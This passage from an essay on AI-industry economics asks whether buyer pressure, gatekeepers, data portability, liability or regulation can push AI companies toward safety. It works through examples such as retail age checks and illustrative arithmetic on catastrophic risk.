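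The best example comes from industry ratings of games and films. The US Federal Trade Commission used to send teenagers aged 13 to 16 to shops and cinemas without a parent. In 2000, 85% of them managed to buy a video game rated for players aged 17 and over, and 46% got into an R-rated film. In the survey published in 2013, the figures had fallen to 13% and 24%. They fell because shops and cinemas had begun to check ages, not because teenagers had become more interested in ratings. The shops and cinemas acted partly because politicians were threatening to make them.

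Another example is the body that sets security standards for businesses that handle card payments, which is one of the models Frazier suggests. Customers hardly ever ask whether a shop meets these standards, but card companies require it, and a shop that can't take cards loses a lot of business. The card companies have a selfish reason to insist, because fraud costs the payment system money.

AI's gatekeepers don't always have such a reason. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, over worries about cheating and inaccurate answers, and dropped the ban in May. That one decision affected hundreds of thousands of pupils, but schools couldn't stop them from using the same chatbot at home. Senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores over the sexualised pictures, but Grok stayed available and people downloaded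 it millions of times in April. Google also had a conflict of interest, since Gemini competes with Grok and a ban would have looked like an attack on a rival.

Apple made a much bigger choice in January 2026, when it picked Google's Gemini as the basis for a new version of its assistant Siri. In a joint statement, the companies said Apple had found Google's technology the most capable, and promised to keep Apple's privacy standards. Apple may have looked at safety too, but the reasons it gave were the ones users most often give. A gatekeeper repairs the attention link only if it cares more about the rating than its customers do. It is most likely to care when it would share the blame or the cost of any harm.

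### Making it easier to leave

Switching tools address the fourth link. A ChatGPT user can ask OpenAI for a file of her data, including her past conversations. The file is a useful archive, but a new chatbot may not be able to use thousands of old messages. It is simpler to import the short notes that many chatbots keep about a user, such as her job and how she likes her emails written. Anthropic offers a prompt that she can paste into her old chatbot to get a list of everything it has stored about her. She then pastes that list into Claude.

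Some things can't move this way. A list of facts about the people who campaigned for GPT-4o would not have recreated the model elsewhere.

Anthropic's import tool arrived during Claude's surge in March, so it may have helped new users stay, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the publicity or the free memory feature. Four in five of the free users in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant, so difficulty switching can't be the main obstacle for most consumers; most of those users had no strong reason to leave.

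Easier switching also helps companies that compete by being less careful. In the earlier break-even example, skipping the safety practice cost the company $120 million, while adopting it cost $170 million, including $120 million lost to a faster rival. If a new tool doubled both the number of customers who leave over safety and the number who leave for a newer model, skipping would cost $240 million and adopting $290 million, so the company would still skip the practice. The tool would change the decision only if it led more customers to switch over safety than to switch for a newer model.

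Portability also makes it easier for people to leave because a chatbot refuses their requests. If they can move their history to a more permissive competitor in a few clicks, a company loses more customers over each safeguard that annoys them. This doesn't justify trapping customers, who benefit from competition in other ways, but portability can favour safety only if buyers also have a good safety rating.

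### When buyers know everything

Even if all these remedies worked perfectly, so that every buyer knew exactly how dangerous each company was and could switch in a minute, buyers would still do very little about the risk of a catastrophe.

A hypothetical company has 50 million subscribers, and its models carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. Each subscriber then has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being among the dead. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess new rules. At that value, removing the danger would be worth about $100 a year to each subscriber, which is more than many people would pay for better privacy.

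But she can't pay to remove the danger. If ending it would take all 50 million subscribers leaving, and each departure reduced it by the same amount, the added safety from her own departure would be worth $0.000002 a year to her. Any inconvenience outweighs that. Better information doesn't help, because she already knows the exact risk.

Even if subscribers could act together, they would pay too little for safety. Removing the danger would be worth $5 billion a year to them combined but $800 billion a year to the whole world, since the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year and fewer than 1 in 100 of the victims would be subscribers. A safety practice that cost $20 billion would therefore not be worth it to subscribers, even if its benefit to the world far exceeded that cost.

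Harms that aren't deadly can escape buyers' pressure in the same way. Askell and colleagues mention the loss of trust in online information as AI use spreads. The damage is spread so thinly, and so many companies contribute to it, that no customer could tell which one to stop buying from. They also point to future generations, who may suffer from today's systems but can't punish a company by switching to a competitor.

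The strongest reply is that people aren't purely selfish. Some shoppers paid an extra dollar a pound for Fair Trade French Roast to help farmers they would never meet. A customer who cares about strangers as much as herself would count all the deaths her departure could be expected to prevent, which is 80,000 divided by 50 million, or 0.0016 a year. At $10 million per death, that is worth $16,000 a year, far more than the price of a subscription. People often justify voting in the same way, since one vote is unlikely to decide an election but would affect millions of people if it did.

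The arithmetic is a good argument for switching on principle, but it depends on two assumptions in the invented example. The first is that losing subscribers makes the company safer. The loss might instead push it to launch faster, or investors might cover the shortfall. The second is that she has somewhere safer to go. If she moves to a competitor whose models are just as dangerous, she saves nobody. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, so a customer worried about catastrophe may not know which company to leave, or whether to give up AI altogether.

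Buyers' pressure may also work without many customers leaving. A damaged brand can make it harder to hire researchers, worry investors and draw legislators' attention, as boycotts and pollution figures have done to other companies. For catastrophic risks, this probably matters more than the lost subscriptions, because a few hundred researchers can slow a company down far more than the same number of customers can.

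But each of these groups has limits. Staff who object may leave, and those who remain may be less worried. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over worries them little more than one that would bankrupt it once. Reputational pressure depends on news that something has gone wrong. OpenAI had to answer for the attack on Hugging Face because it had happened, but before the first catastrophe of its kind, there is no earlier scandal to react to. Legislators can act before then, but in that case the law binds the company, and buyers have helped only by making the subject hard to ignore.

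Liability makes a company pay for harm to strangers, whether or not its customers care. But the company can't pay more than it has, and a catastrophe might leave no working court to make it pay. Askell and colleagues add that if AI advances in sudden leaps, lawsuits may come too late to influence the companies that matter. They think safeguards that apply in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better in that case.

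Binding rules can apply before anyone is hurt, and they don't depend on each buyer acting alone. A rule that covers every developer also keeps any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests to launch first. Singapore's rule for routers is a small example. Shoppers had little reason to pay to protect strangers, and now they won't be able to refuse.

Rules can fail too. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, that bad rules can increase danger, and that companies can move to another country. To enforce a rule against dangerous models, regulators need a test to identify them, and safety ratings lack such a test too.
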